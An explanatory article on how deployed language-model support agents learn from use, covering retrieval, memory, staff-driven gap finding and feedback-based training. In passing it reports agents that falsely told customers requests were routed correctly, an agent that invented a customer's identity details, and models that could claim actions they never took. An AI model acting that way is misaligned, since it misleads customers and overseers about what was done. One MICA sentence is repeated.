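# How deployed language models learn from use, and how to measure what they have learned

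## What a frozen model lacks when it goes to work

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies use these models as agents, which are programs that talk with customers and use software tools to look things up and change records. The model inside an agent usually stops learning before it is deployed, but the work keeps turning up information that wasn't in the training data, such as a fee that went up last month or a step that every clerk knows but isn't in any manual. Continual learning means using that information to get better at the job without losing existing abilities.

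### Training, context and search

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, divide training into three stages. In pre-training, the model processes books, websites and academic papers, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then computes a loss,

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

which measures how improbable the model rated the tokens that really came next, averaged over the T tokens of a text. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix how the model responds, so that the loss falls. Fine-tuning applies the same kind of loss to a smaller, chosen set of data, typically instructions paired with good responses. In the alignment stage, developers change the weights again, this time using people's judgements of which answers are better. The programmer Simon Willison describes the end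 product as a blob of numbers many gigabytes in size.

A deployed model also has its context, the text it receives when it answers. This includes the company's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the output of software tools. A rule in the context can steer the answer without changing the weights. The context can be long. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's specification page for a model released in September 2026, lists a context of one million tokens.

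Retrieval fills part of that space. The agent sends a query to a search program, which ranks the company's documents by shared words or closeness of meaning, and the best matches go into the context. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) call this the industry's current way of supplying agents with knowledge, and a strong but static foundation. They develop their own memory system, so they have an interest in calling retrieval static, but the description is accurate because search over a fixed set of documents returns only what someone has already written.

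The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) simplifies the usual life of a model to a cycle of training, freezing, evaluation and deployment, and illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Developers train CodeBot on code up to some date and fix its weights. Evaluators test that fixed version, and users then work with it for months. They may correct the same mistake a hundred times without changing the model. Eventually the developers collect feedback, then train, test and deploy a second version. Because the weights are frozen, the test results apply to the same model that users get. That assurance weakens once the weights start to change.

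More frequent retraining would narrow the gap between the model and the world without closing it. Chen and colleagues point to the cost of repeating pre-training, and to privacy rules that keep sensitive and proprietary data out of the training set however often developers rebuild it. The delay between a model's training cutoff and its release can now be short. Claude Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, about two months before its release. But models with much earlier cutoffs remain in service. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and warns that models may not be aware of later events. Even with no delay, the training data would not include a bank's internal manual, because the manual was never public.

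### Five kinds of missing knowledge

A deployed agent encounters five kinds of knowledge that are not in its training data: private policy, facts that have changed since training, practice nobody wrote down, facts about a particular customer, and the results of its own actions. They differ mainly in where the agent can find the answer.

A company's private policies are in its documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and apply such policies at a simulated bank. The bank's 698 documents cover topics such as the price of express shipping, the conditions for closing an account, and the procedure for ordering a replacement card after fraud, loss, theft or damage. In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules for that card, together with the customer's transaction history, require the agent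 to cancel it. The agent cannot work this out from general knowledge of banking, so it has to find the right documents and apply them correctly. Even with the right documents for each task already in the context, the best model tested completed only about 40% of the tasks.

A model can often easily look up facts that have changed since its training cutoff, but the old versions usually remain in the records. A bank's agent may quote last year's fee for foreign payments because last year's fee sheet still comes up in the search results. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by having a coding model build a support agent from a company's records and update it as the company's policies changed. At a simulated airline, agents that worked from the raw documents had pass rates 11 to 13 percentage points lower on tickets under changed rules than on tickets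 under entirely new ones. The gap was 3 to 7 points for agents whose builders had condensed the documents and rewrote the condensed version at every stage.

Only the people who do the work know the practices that nobody wrote down. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a case from an Amazon support queue in which a user asked why a long-running analysis job had vanished. The agent consulted the documentation and offered two plausible explanations, that an automated pipeline had replaced the job or that the default view was hiding it. But the engineer on duty found that a scheduled patch had reset the machine in the middle of the job, and that the restarted job faced a time limit that no document mentioned.

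Such additions from staff are common. Masoero compared 192 pairs of answers, one from the agent and one from an engineer, using three language models as judges. In 83.9% of the pairs, the engineer made a correct and material point that the agent had missed, typically about permissions, escalations or the temporary state of a system. Some of those points were in the documentation but hard to find, so the figure overstates how much knowledge was unwritten. The agent also made points that the engineer had left out in 91.1% of the pairs.

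Missing facts about one customer call for a different remedy. The agent can find out whether a card was stolen or mislaid by asking the customer. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which concerns another customer-support system, separates missing facts about a particular customer from missing general rules. A missing rule should be added to a document, whereas a missing fact suggests that the records or tools are incomplete. Devanathan and colleagues wrote many of their test tickets in pairs that share an opening message but have different private details and different correct outcomes, so an agent that guesses from the opening message alone fails at least one ticket in each pair. Facts about one customer should not become general lessons, and Tablan and colleagues instruct their agent not to save names or account numbers in its lessons.

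Some information, such as whether a replacement card arrived or a supervisor had to redo a request, exists only after the agent acts. Tablan and colleagues distinguish an outcome verdict, which indicates only whether an episode succeeded, from a correction, which supplies the right action after a failure. Ordinary support work produces both. If the system cannot store them, an agent that resolves a difficult request today must work out the solution again when the same request comes back tomorrow.

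### The replacement card

Suppose that a bank's support agent receives a request to replace a damaged card. The manual explains how to order a replacement, and the agent follows it exactly. The replacement fails. It will always fail unless someone closes the old card first, a quirk of the bank's systems that the card department discovered by trial and error and never put in writing. A member of staff takes over, closes the old card, orders again, and the customer is satisfied. The next customer with a damaged card runs into the same failure. (The bank and its rule are invented, but the vanished analysis job at Amazon has the same shape.)

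A stronger model does not solve this, because the missing information is a fact about one bank. Imagine a second bank with an identical manual, where closing the old card first blocks the replacement. An agent that has only the manual and the customer's request receives the same text at both banks, so it has no basis for acting differently, and any fixed policy is wrong at one of them. After a failure, a capable model might well guess that the old card must be closed first, and at the first bank it would be right. But closing a customer's card is a serious step to take on a guess, and the model would not retain even a correct guess after the conversation ends.

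Searching the documents fails because none of them contains the rule. Pasting the whole manual into the context instead wouldn't help. Shi and colleagues' documents total about 195,000 tokens and would fit several times over into the context of Claude Fable 5.1, but the rule would still be missing. A search returns the closest match, here the ordinary procedure for replacements, which makes the wrong answer look well supported. Masoero similarly describes the agent's reply about the vanished job as coherent and grounded, but wrong.

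Devanathan and colleagues came close to testing this point directly. They took a set of company documents that stated every rule a support agent needed and deleted the clause naming the team responsible for exports of audit logs. Seven frontier models each built an agent from the remaining text. The correct behaviour was to leave the team field untouched or hand the ticket to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every affected ticket. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a note marked as no longer applicable, and assured customers that the requests were on their way there.

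The result has limits. All the agents ran on the same underlying model, so the experiment varied the strength of the builder, not of the model talking to customers, and each configuration ran only once. The experiment also rewarded restraint, so a more careful agent would have passed by declining to guess. That is a real improvement, but the agent still could not have told the customer which team handles the logs. Similarly, with the card, an agent that stops and asks for help does less damage than one that keeps placing failed orders, but it learns the rule only if the answer reaches it, from the failed order or from the colleague who fixed the problem, and is retained.

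### What counts as learning

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, give a general rule for how experience can stay in a system:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here n counts the updates, θ (theta) is the model's weights, s is the state the system keeps outside the weights, and e is experience, meaning records of conversations, tool results and any feedback. The procedure U turns the old weights and state into the new ones, and may change θ, s or both. Zhao and colleagues use "continual learning" for updates that aim to improve later performance while preserving useful earlier abilities. A change that fixes card replacements but ruins refunds falls short of that goal.

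When the model is frozen, θ does not change, so the left-hand side becomes (θₙ, sₙ₊₁) and everything the system learns must go into s. In an agent, the harness holds this state. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its context and carries out its actions. The state can include a procedure for using a tool, a user's preferences, or a warning about an approach that failed.

The card rule can enter this system in several ways. If a member of staff tells the agent in mid-conversation to close the old card first, the instruction goes into the context and the agent can follow it at once. Zhao and colleagues count the current context as part of the state s, so this changes s, but the change ends with the conversation unless the harness saves the instruction. To remember the rule across conversations, the system has to write it to a memory outside the model and fetch it when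 another customer reports a damaged card. This leaves the weights θ unchanged. Retraining changes them, as when the bank fine-tunes the model on corrected conversations until it closes the old card first with no note in its context. Plain search over a fixed manual makes no lasting change to θ or s, so the agent doesn't get better at replacing cards with repetition.

The "memory" of a consumer chatbot is usually stored state. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude keeps information from chats in a separate database, and compares Claude to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

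Some writers use "continual learning" only for changes to the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does so because changing the weights and storing documents carry different risks. An operator can delete a harmful document from a store but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That difference is real, but the narrow definition excludes the memories and skills that products such as Claude Cowork and Codex already carry from one task to the next. A bank that wants its replacement cards to go through has reason to consider both routes.

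Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to 1989, when research on training neural networks on one task after another showed that updates to shared weights could overwrite what a network had learned before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. During the 1990s researchers set the broader aim of building systems that accumulate knowledge and use earlier lessons to learn later ones faster. Work published in 2020 showed that a large language model could pick up a task from a few examples in its context while its weights stayed fixed, and the chatbots that followed were deployed with frozen weights. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers often rank continual learning first among the abilities still missing for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. From 2023 onward, developers began to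 build agents that store lessons from feedback and reuse them in later tasks.

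## Finding the knowledge that is missing

People who know an unwritten rule rarely think to mention it, but a support department can look for such rules by comparing the answer its AI agent would have given with what an experienced employee did. Where the two differ, the employee may have used knowledge that the documents lack. Amazon and ByteDance have each built a version of this comparison into live support work, while Airbnb asks its staff to point out the gaps.

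### From a failed order to a corrected manual

Masoero's system at Amazon, the source of the wrong answer about the vanished analysis job, uses a chain of agents to make the comparison. The bank could do the same for its replacement cards.

When a request arrives, the first agent drafts an answer using only the documents. For the damaged card, it cites the manual and proposes ordering a replacement. Amazon runs the agent in shadow mode, which means the draft goes to the engineer on duty instead of the customer, so a wrong draft does little harm. A bank employee then handles the request. When the replacement order fails, the employee closes the old card and orders again.

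Another agent compares the draft with the human solution and picks out what the draft lacked. This works only if the solution is on record. For example, a staff member may tell the customer only that a new card is on its way, while the closing of the old card appears only in the log of the bank's card system. Comparing the draft with this message would find nothing useful. The bank has to include the staff member's actions in the comparison, or ask them to write a line about what they did.

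A difference between the two answers does not prove that the documents lack anything, because the search may have missed the right page. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that separates these cases for a support assistant at Argonne National Laboratory, which runs supercomputers for outside scientists. The program first checks whether the passages that the search returned were enough to answer the question. If they were, the model or its instructions caused the problem. If not, the program searches the whole collection much more widely. If it finds the answer there, the search needs repair. Otherwise, someone has to write a new page. The program makes both checks without using the assistant's answer, so that a bad answer isn't mistaken for a bad search. After several rounds of improvement, the full diagnosis matched that of human experts in 123 of 150 cases.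 Neither search would find the card rule.

The system then adds the gap to a shared list, with the original ticket, the document that needs changing and a suggested fix. Masoero's list has categories for missing, outdated, contradictory and vague text and for broken links, and more than 90% of its entries were for missing text. If another customer has the same problem, the system raises the count on the existing entry, which moves it up the queue. Eleven of Amazon's gaps came up in two to four tickets each.

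Next, an agent drafts the correction. For the bank, this would be an instruction in the replacement procedure to close the damaged card before ordering a new one. The agent checks its draft and submits it to a person for approval. The reviewer has to decide how far the rule extends, because one case doesn't show this. The rule may not hold for lost cards, which the bank may already have frozen. Closing the card may also have been unnecessary, if a second order would have gone through anyway. Someone in the card department would know, and might also decide that the card system is at fault and that the bank should repair it instead of documenting a workaround. Amazon's system sends product faults to the engineers responsible.

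Once the reviewer approves the sentence, it is added to the documents that the agent searches, without any change to the model's weights. The next customer with a damaged card then gets a working replacement.

### Amazon's 43 days

Masoero ran the system for 43 days on the support queue of a service for A/B tests (experiments that compare two versions of a product). It processed 499 tickets and logged 92 gaps. At least 34 of the gaps came from tickets that staff had already resolved, and 28 came from new ones. A department with an archive of past cases can therefore start looking for gaps before its agent answers any customers.

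The comparison is most useful when the drafts are mostly right, because otherwise many of the differences just reflect the agent's own mistakes. To check the drafts' accuracy, Masoero split 192 of them into 1,121 factual claims and had three language models compare each claim with the engineer's reply. The replies addressed 302 of the claims and supported 245 of those, or 81.1%. This method could not check 72.5% of all the claims, because engineers write short replies that cover only what the customer asked. The accuracy figure also depends on the judges. A fourth model, from the same developer as the agent's own model, counted 164 wrong claims compared with the panel's 57, which would lower accuracy to 63%.

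The engineers' additions matter more for finding gaps. Engineers supplied something the agent had missed in 83.9% of pairs, or about 161, yet the whole pilot logged only 92 gaps. Part of the difference is legitimate, since a manual shouldn't record that an engineer granted someone a permission or that a server was down on Tuesday. But the system also overlooked some gaps. In one case, the agent correctly explained how three technical documents were related, but it logged a gap only after the user wrote back to suggest a cross-reference so that others wouldn't have to repeat the search.

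To test whether repairs help, Masoero compared the agent's original answers to 35 tickets with new answers it wrote after the documentation changed. The judges did not know which answer was older, and preferred the newer one in 25 cases (71.4%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 84%. These cases also had the most room to improve, because Masoero chose tickets on which the agent had reported low or medium confidence in its first answer. Only 40 of 231 tickets met that condition, and 5 of those had no stored answer to compare. Each test also reused the ticket that had exposed the gap, so the results don't show whether the agent would do better on a new question about the same subject.

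Some of the later answers might have improved even without the repairs. Models often answer the same question differently on a second attempt, which can easily improve on a weak first answer. Jiang and colleagues allow for this by running the unchanged system again and comparing the repaired system with that second run. In their tests, about a quarter of the answers changed between the two runs of the unchanged system. Masoero's comparison has no such control, so the 71.4% probably overstates the effect of the repairs.

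The number of repairs is uncertain too. The list marks all 92 gaps as "fixed", but most of them received that status together as the pilot closed. Only 7 have a tagged commit, a dated change in the documentation's edit history that names the gap. For those 7, the history confirms that someone changed the text after the system found the gap. People may well have fixed others without adding a tag, so the true number is between 7 and 92. A bank that wants to know whether the card rule reached its manual should check the manual's edit history, then try the agent on a new request.

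### Asking staff while they work

Amazon's system uses the two answers to infer what knowledge is missing, whereas Airbnb asked its staff directly. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 support staff assessed an AI system's suggestions while serving customers in the United States. In more than 5,000 cases, they chose the better of two suggested replies, noted whether they had used it and why, rated the relevance of the documents retrieved for it, and added any knowledge the system had lacked. That knowledge could be a policy the search had failed to find or a good practice nobody had recorded. Each person annotated about 11 cases a day and remained about as productive as colleagues who did no annotation.

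Airbnb then retrained its search, ranking and answer-writing models on a mix of the new notes and older data. The share of relevant documents that the search placed among its first 75 results rose from 63.4% to 70.8%. Among the top eight documents, the share that was relevant rose from 35.7% to 41.0%. A helpfulness score, which combines the verdicts of two automated judges, rose from 0.658 to 0.713. The time needed to update the models fell from three months to weeks.

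Much of the improvement did not depend on live annotation. Airbnb also trained models on notes people made later from conversation logs, and these models reached 67.0%, 39.4% and 0.691 on the same three measures. The test cases came from the live pilot, which may have favoured the models trained on live notes. The scores also don't measure how many unwritten practices Airbnb captured, because they rise when the search gets better at finding existing documents too.

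Timing made a clear difference for only one of the four kinds of annotation, the flagging of missing knowledge. In a separate test on about 2,000 cases, Airbnb compared annotations that staff made during a conversation with ones they made after it ended. Reviewers checked whether each annotation was consistent with what the staff member had told the customer. For missing knowledge, agreement was 76.5% when staff flagged it during the conversation and 63.9% when they flagged it afterwards.

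The likely reason is that people have to say what the system lacked from memory. They can choose the better of two replies by rereading them, but after the conversation there may be nothing on the screen to remind them what they themselves relied on. For example, a bank employee who closed an old card this morning may remember by the afternoon only that the replacement went through.

The 12-point difference averages the gains of two kinds of reviewer, and most of it comes from the language model, whose agreement rose from 57.6% to 76.1%. Human reviewers' agreement rose from 70.3% to 76.8%. Even this smaller gain looks worthwhile, because a typical flag took less than two minutes. Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb recommend flagging missing knowledge immediately wherever reply deadlines allow, and leaving the other notes until later. They also warn that staff may tire of annotating over longer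 periods, which their short pilot could not test.

### Learning without an approval step

Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud-computing platform, receives thousands of support requests a day. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes its agent Vigil, which learns from these conversations without a person approving new entries.

Vigil joins a conversation after a member of staff has taken over, and answers the customer's questions when it can. If it has no answer, it waits for the staff member's, extracts the solution and stores it as a question with its answer. If it did answer, it later reviews the rest of the conversation. When the staff member agreed with Vigil, or nobody returned to the subject, it keeps the knowledge it had used. If the staff member's answer was very different, it deletes the stored entry that led to its own answer. If the difference was small, it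 rewrites the entry, usually to add a condition. It also collects documents that staff link to in the conversation.

The main advantage is speed. In June 2025, a customer's service failed because the machine running it had a fault, and the automatic transfer to another machine didn't work. Staff suggested moving the service by hand. When another customer reported the same fault later that day, Vigil proposed this workaround before staff had replied. A correction that has to wait for approval could easily arrive after such an incident is over.

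But a lesson from one conversation can be too broad. In July 2025, a customer's file uploads failed with a signature error because of the way an unofficial software kit encoded file names. Vigil stored the solution and offered it to the next customer with the same error. That solution was wrong for the second customer, who was using a version of another kit with its own known bug. Vigil then added the distinction to its entry. The bank's agent could make a similar mistake if it learned to close the old card while handling a damaged one, and then closed a card that a customer had only mislaid. That would be harder to fix than a wrong suggestion about file names.

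Between March 2025 and January 2026, Vigil processed 131,433 support conversations and stored 272,325 entries, about two per conversation. At one minute per entry, checking them by hand would take more than 4,500 hours, which is probably why ByteDance automated the job.

Liu and colleagues had a language model judge the accuracy of Vigil's answers in 300 sampled conversations. The version that Volcano Engine uses answered 59.1% correctly, compared with 15.4% for the underlying model alone. That baseline is weak because the model alone had none of the company's knowledge, and even an ordinary document search would probably have beaten it. A better comparison is with a version of Vigil that stored new knowledge but never reviewed its past answers. It scored 40.9%, so the reviews added about 18 percentage points. Still, about four in ten answers were wrong, and Vigil sends them straight into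 the conversation. A staff member is there to correct them, but a bank could hardly accept that error rate from an agent that closes cards on its own.

### Skilled practice in transcripts

The card rule is unwritten, but anyone who knows it can state it in a sentence. Good support staff also have tacit knowledge, which is much harder to put into words, such as when to ask one more question before suggesting a solution, or how to calm an angry customer. Comparing a draft with a final answer is unlikely to produce a written rule for this kind of knowledge, but a model trained on many conversations might still learn it.

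*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provides some of the best evidence that this happens. It studies a large software company whose support staff, mostly in the Philippines, help small American businesses with matters such as payroll and taxes. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and fine-tuned on past conversations labelled with their outcomes. Its developer gave extra weight to conversations by the top performers. The assistant suggested replies and relevant documents, which staff could use or ignore.

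Only two trainers were available to introduce the assistant, so people in the same team got access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare each person's change in performance with that of co-workers who did not yet have access. Their data covered 5,172 staff and 3 million conversations. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems a person resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. New staff with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. Managers decided who got access first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small randomised pilot produced similar results.

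One would expect this pattern if the assistant passed on the habits of the best staff, since they would have little to learn from it. Two other results support this explanation. The language of the least and most skilled staff became more alike, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. During outages, people who had used the assistant for several months still finished conversations faster than they had before it was introduced. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, although outages were rare and the estimates are rough.

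The study doesn't show exactly what the assistant passed on. Some of the benefit may have come from its links to documents or its fluent English, and the study had no comparison version trained without the top performers' conversations. The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, and made no suggestion when it had too few past examples of a topic. A new quirk like the card rule first appears in one or two conversations, so a system that relies on training with many transcripts would probably learn it late, while a written note could help the next customer.

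Transcripts also need editing before a model can learn from them safely. In *Before the Ticket*, Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026) worked with 15,268 support tickets from Purdue University's computing centre. Many of the replies described something a staff member had done, such as increasing a user's storage, or a temporary problem, such as maintenance. A model trained on them would claim to have done things it cannot do. Barezi and colleagues therefore used a language model to turn these replies into advice for the user, then removed 632 that still described a completed action or a temporary state. At the bank, a reply such as "I've closed your old card and ordered a new one" contains the rule, but an agent needs it as an instruction.

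Later models may also have fewer good examples to learn from if skilled people stop working out their own solutions. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Alibaba that gave randomly chosen support staff an AI assistant. Weaker staff again gained the most, but among the top fifth, customer ratings fell and more customers returned with the same problem within three days. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small declines in quality among the best staff, who nonetheless followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time.

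### Silent errors and the cost of review

All these methods work best when somebody notices that an answer was wrong. If the bank changes its card system and a step in the manual no longer works, a customer may give up and use another bank's card without correcting the answer. Vigil would treat the silence as a sign that its answer was right. Even a closed ticket is weak evidence of success. At Argonne, Jiang and colleagues found that 18% of the tickets marked complete still had an unresolved problem, while 319 resolved tickets had never been marked complete.

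Amazon tried two ways of finding errors that nobody had reported. One agent made up questions on subjects that had not appeared in the support queue, and this exposed 6 gaps. Another watched for software changes and looked up which documents described the affected parts. It found nothing in 43 days, but its lookup table covered only 21 documents, so it would have missed a change that affected any other document.

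The problem could grow as agents take over more of the work. In shadow mode, staff still handle the tickets, so there is usually a human answer to compare with the draft. Once an agent deals with customers directly, staff see mainly the requests it hands over, and may never see its confident mistakes. A bank could keep sending a random sample of ordinary requests to its staff. That would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save, but staff could still find mistakes that neither the agent nor the customer had detected.

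Human approval protects the documents from errors but delays useful changes. When Jiang and colleagues published their results, none of the proposed documentation changes at Argonne had yet passed review and reached the live assistant. Amazon's agent drafts a correction in less than five minutes, but Masoero did not measure how long people spent checking and rewriting the drafts, so it is unclear whether the system saves work overall. Evidence from medicine suggests it may not. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients, in which doctors with access to drafts by GPT-4, a model from 2023, spent more time reading and no less time replying. Newer models write better drafts, but people still need time to read them.

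Reviewers can also miss what a draft leaves out. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A reviewer in the bank's card department could easily confirm that staff should close the old card before ordering a new one, but might not notice that the draft doesn't cover a customer who is travelling and has no other way to pay.

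## Turning outcomes and customer reactions into a learning signal

Most conversations with a support agent never reach an employee, so nobody supplies an expert answer to compare with the agent's. A system can still learn from customers' reactions and the bank's own records, but the most plentiful signals are the weakest evidence of whether an answer was right.

### Five signals, from silence to correction

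Silence is the weakest signal because every conversation ends in it, whether the customer is satisfied or has given up. Even a satisfied customer may not have been helped. Someone whose card replacement is about to fail may leave the chat content because the agent has just said that a new card is on its way. ByteDance's Vigil treats such silence as approval. The program in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) interprets users' reactions but learns nothing from silence, which is safer.

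A thumbs up or down arrives within seconds and shows whether the customer liked the reply, but very few people give one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found heart reactions on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. At that rate, 100,000 replies from the bank's agent would get about 100 hearts. People often used hearts to end a conversation warmly. Still, new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later, which suggests that they enjoyed the chatbot but not that its answers were correct.

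A follow-up message is more informative and much more common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Excluding opening requests, users tried again with some feedback on the previous answer in about 36% of their messages, and gave praise in fewer than 2%. The rate depends heavily on what counts as feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) annotated 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages.

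Many follow-ups concern only the person who wrote them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who wants pasta may still want cheese. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a model to judge which complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and the model kept 47.9% of them.

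In the damaged card example, the outcome verdict comes from the bank's log, which shows whether the replacement went through. This kind of verdict can cover every case that leaves a record, but it may come within seconds, as an error from the card system, or weeks later, as a complaint. It can also mislead, for example when the log shows a successful replacement but the card was sent to an old address. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) also points out that the recorded consequence of an action does not show what a better action would have been.

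When a member of staff corrects a mistake by closing the old card and ordering again, the log contains the missing step. Corrections are the strongest signal, but they are usually the rarest because they need someone who knows the answer and has time to give it. They can still mislead if the system applies them too widely, and they seem to work best when they address the particular step that went wrong. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a problem-solving model with three kinds of feedback. A step-by-step critique of the model's own work beat a pass-or-fail reward by 16.1 points and a complete reference solution by 5.3.

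### When customers give thanks for a failure

Polite people thank an assistant even when it has failed them, and Kongsilp tested what happens when a system mistakes those thanks for success. A very small language model worked through 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night, Kongsilp trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge assessed attempts by their true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week.

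Kongsilp then used a judge that read only the shopper's request and reaction. In three of five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each of those runs, the judge had accepted one to three polite farewells. One shopper asked for loafers, and the agent bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, and the judge gave this the top score.

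A revised judge first checked whether the message gave a clear verdict on the result. It classified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. With this judge, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks. But it also rejected much genuine approval, and with few lessons accepted, those four runs fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60.

Reading customers' reactions more accurately doesn't help when the customers don't know the outcome. Kongsilp repeated the test on τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which customers see the conversation but not the company's database. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Training on true outcomes also lowered the overall score, so bad lessons were not the only problem. The models were tiny and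 the customers simulated, and a larger model might be harder to damage. But the bank's customers are in the same position, because they can't see into the card system either.

### Which of twenty turns caused the failure

Suppose the conversation about the damaged card runs to twenty turns. The agent checks the customer's identity, searches the manual, confirms an address, orders the card and promises delivery. Later the log shows that the order failed. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of deciding which turns contributed to the failure.

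The usual training method here is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A common version compares several attempts at the same task. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) gives the formula for the credit A of one attempt:

A = (R − μ) / (σ + ε)

R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R across the attempts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of four attempts succeeds, its credit is about 1.7, and each failed attempt gets about −0.6. Every token the agent produced in an attempt receives the same credit, so training discourages a correct identity check in a failed attempt as strongly as it discourages the mistaken order. If all four attempts fail, as they probably would while the agent doesn't know the card rule, every credit is zero and the agent learns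 nothing from them.

Replaying the conversation from each turn could help find the bad one, but every changed reply leads to a different conversation. *MICA* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, notes that the number of replays needed to compare replies turn by turn grows exponentially with the conversation's length. Two options at each of twenty turns already give more than a million paths. *MICA* avoids these replays by combining a score for each reply with the total of the scores that follow it.

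 *MICA* avoids such replays by combining a score for each reply with the total of the scores that follow it.

*TRACE* (2026) scores each turn separately, so training can discourage a bad step and keep the good ones. In one eight-turn web search that ended in a wrong answer, the seventh turn received −3.48, while the first and sixth received about +2. In another search, the agent had already found the right page, but it looked for the exact word "autoharp", got no match and concluded that nothing fitted. That turn received −3.41.

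Guessing which step went wrong without new evidence is less useful. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) found that spreading credit evenly across the turns worked better than concentrating it on turns picked by a rule of thumb. Automatic checkers add evidence, but only about steps that change a record. A checker at the bank could detect that the agent had closed a card, but not that it had read the wrong page of the manual.

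The replacement card raises another problem because the agent's mistake was to skip a step. However the system divides credit among the twenty turns, it cannot reward closing the old card if the agent never did it.

### The next message as hindsight

A customer's next message may supply the missing information. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn such messages into a training signal without anyone labelling them. They take the answer that the model has already given and compute the probability of each token twice, once with the original conversation in the context and once with the user's follow-up added. The credit for token i is

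Aᵢ = log [ P(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ],

where x is the conversation so far, y is the answer and o is the follow-up. Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.60 at first, and 0.05 with the complaint in its context (these numbers are invented). The comma's credit is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.80 to 0.90, its credit is only about +0.1. The method therefore identifies which part of the answer was at fault. It is a form of self-distillation, in which a model with extra information teaches the same model without it.

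Unrelated follow-ups do little harm. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the credits for the email were close to zero. But the method depends on what the model can infer from the follow-up. If the customer writes that the order bounced because the old card was still open, the model can probably work out that it should have closed that card first. It can infer much less from a message like "It still hasn't come."

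*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) found that training could leave a model worse than before when the teacher had a complete successful conversation in its context. The teacher rewarded copying that conversation instead of making the right decision at each turn. In one case, a service agent had invented a customer's identity details, and the system had replied only that it found no such user. The paper proposes condensing what happened later into feedback on the turn in question.

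### What models have learned from real conversations

Jin and colleagues at Meta had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrite answers that WildChat users had complained about, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. They also gave it a summary of each user's past preferences. A judge model compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, and Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% to 54.9%. The same procedure without the complaints reached 47.3%, so the complaints added less than 8 points. Quality filtering mattered more, since the gain shrank to 2.5 points when the researchers stopped removing poor requests and rewrites.

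Kleine Buening and colleagues applied their hindsight method to 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B, another small model, improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller and its score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. The tests covered general abilities such as following instructions, so they don't show whether a model can learn a particular fact from its users, such as the card rule.

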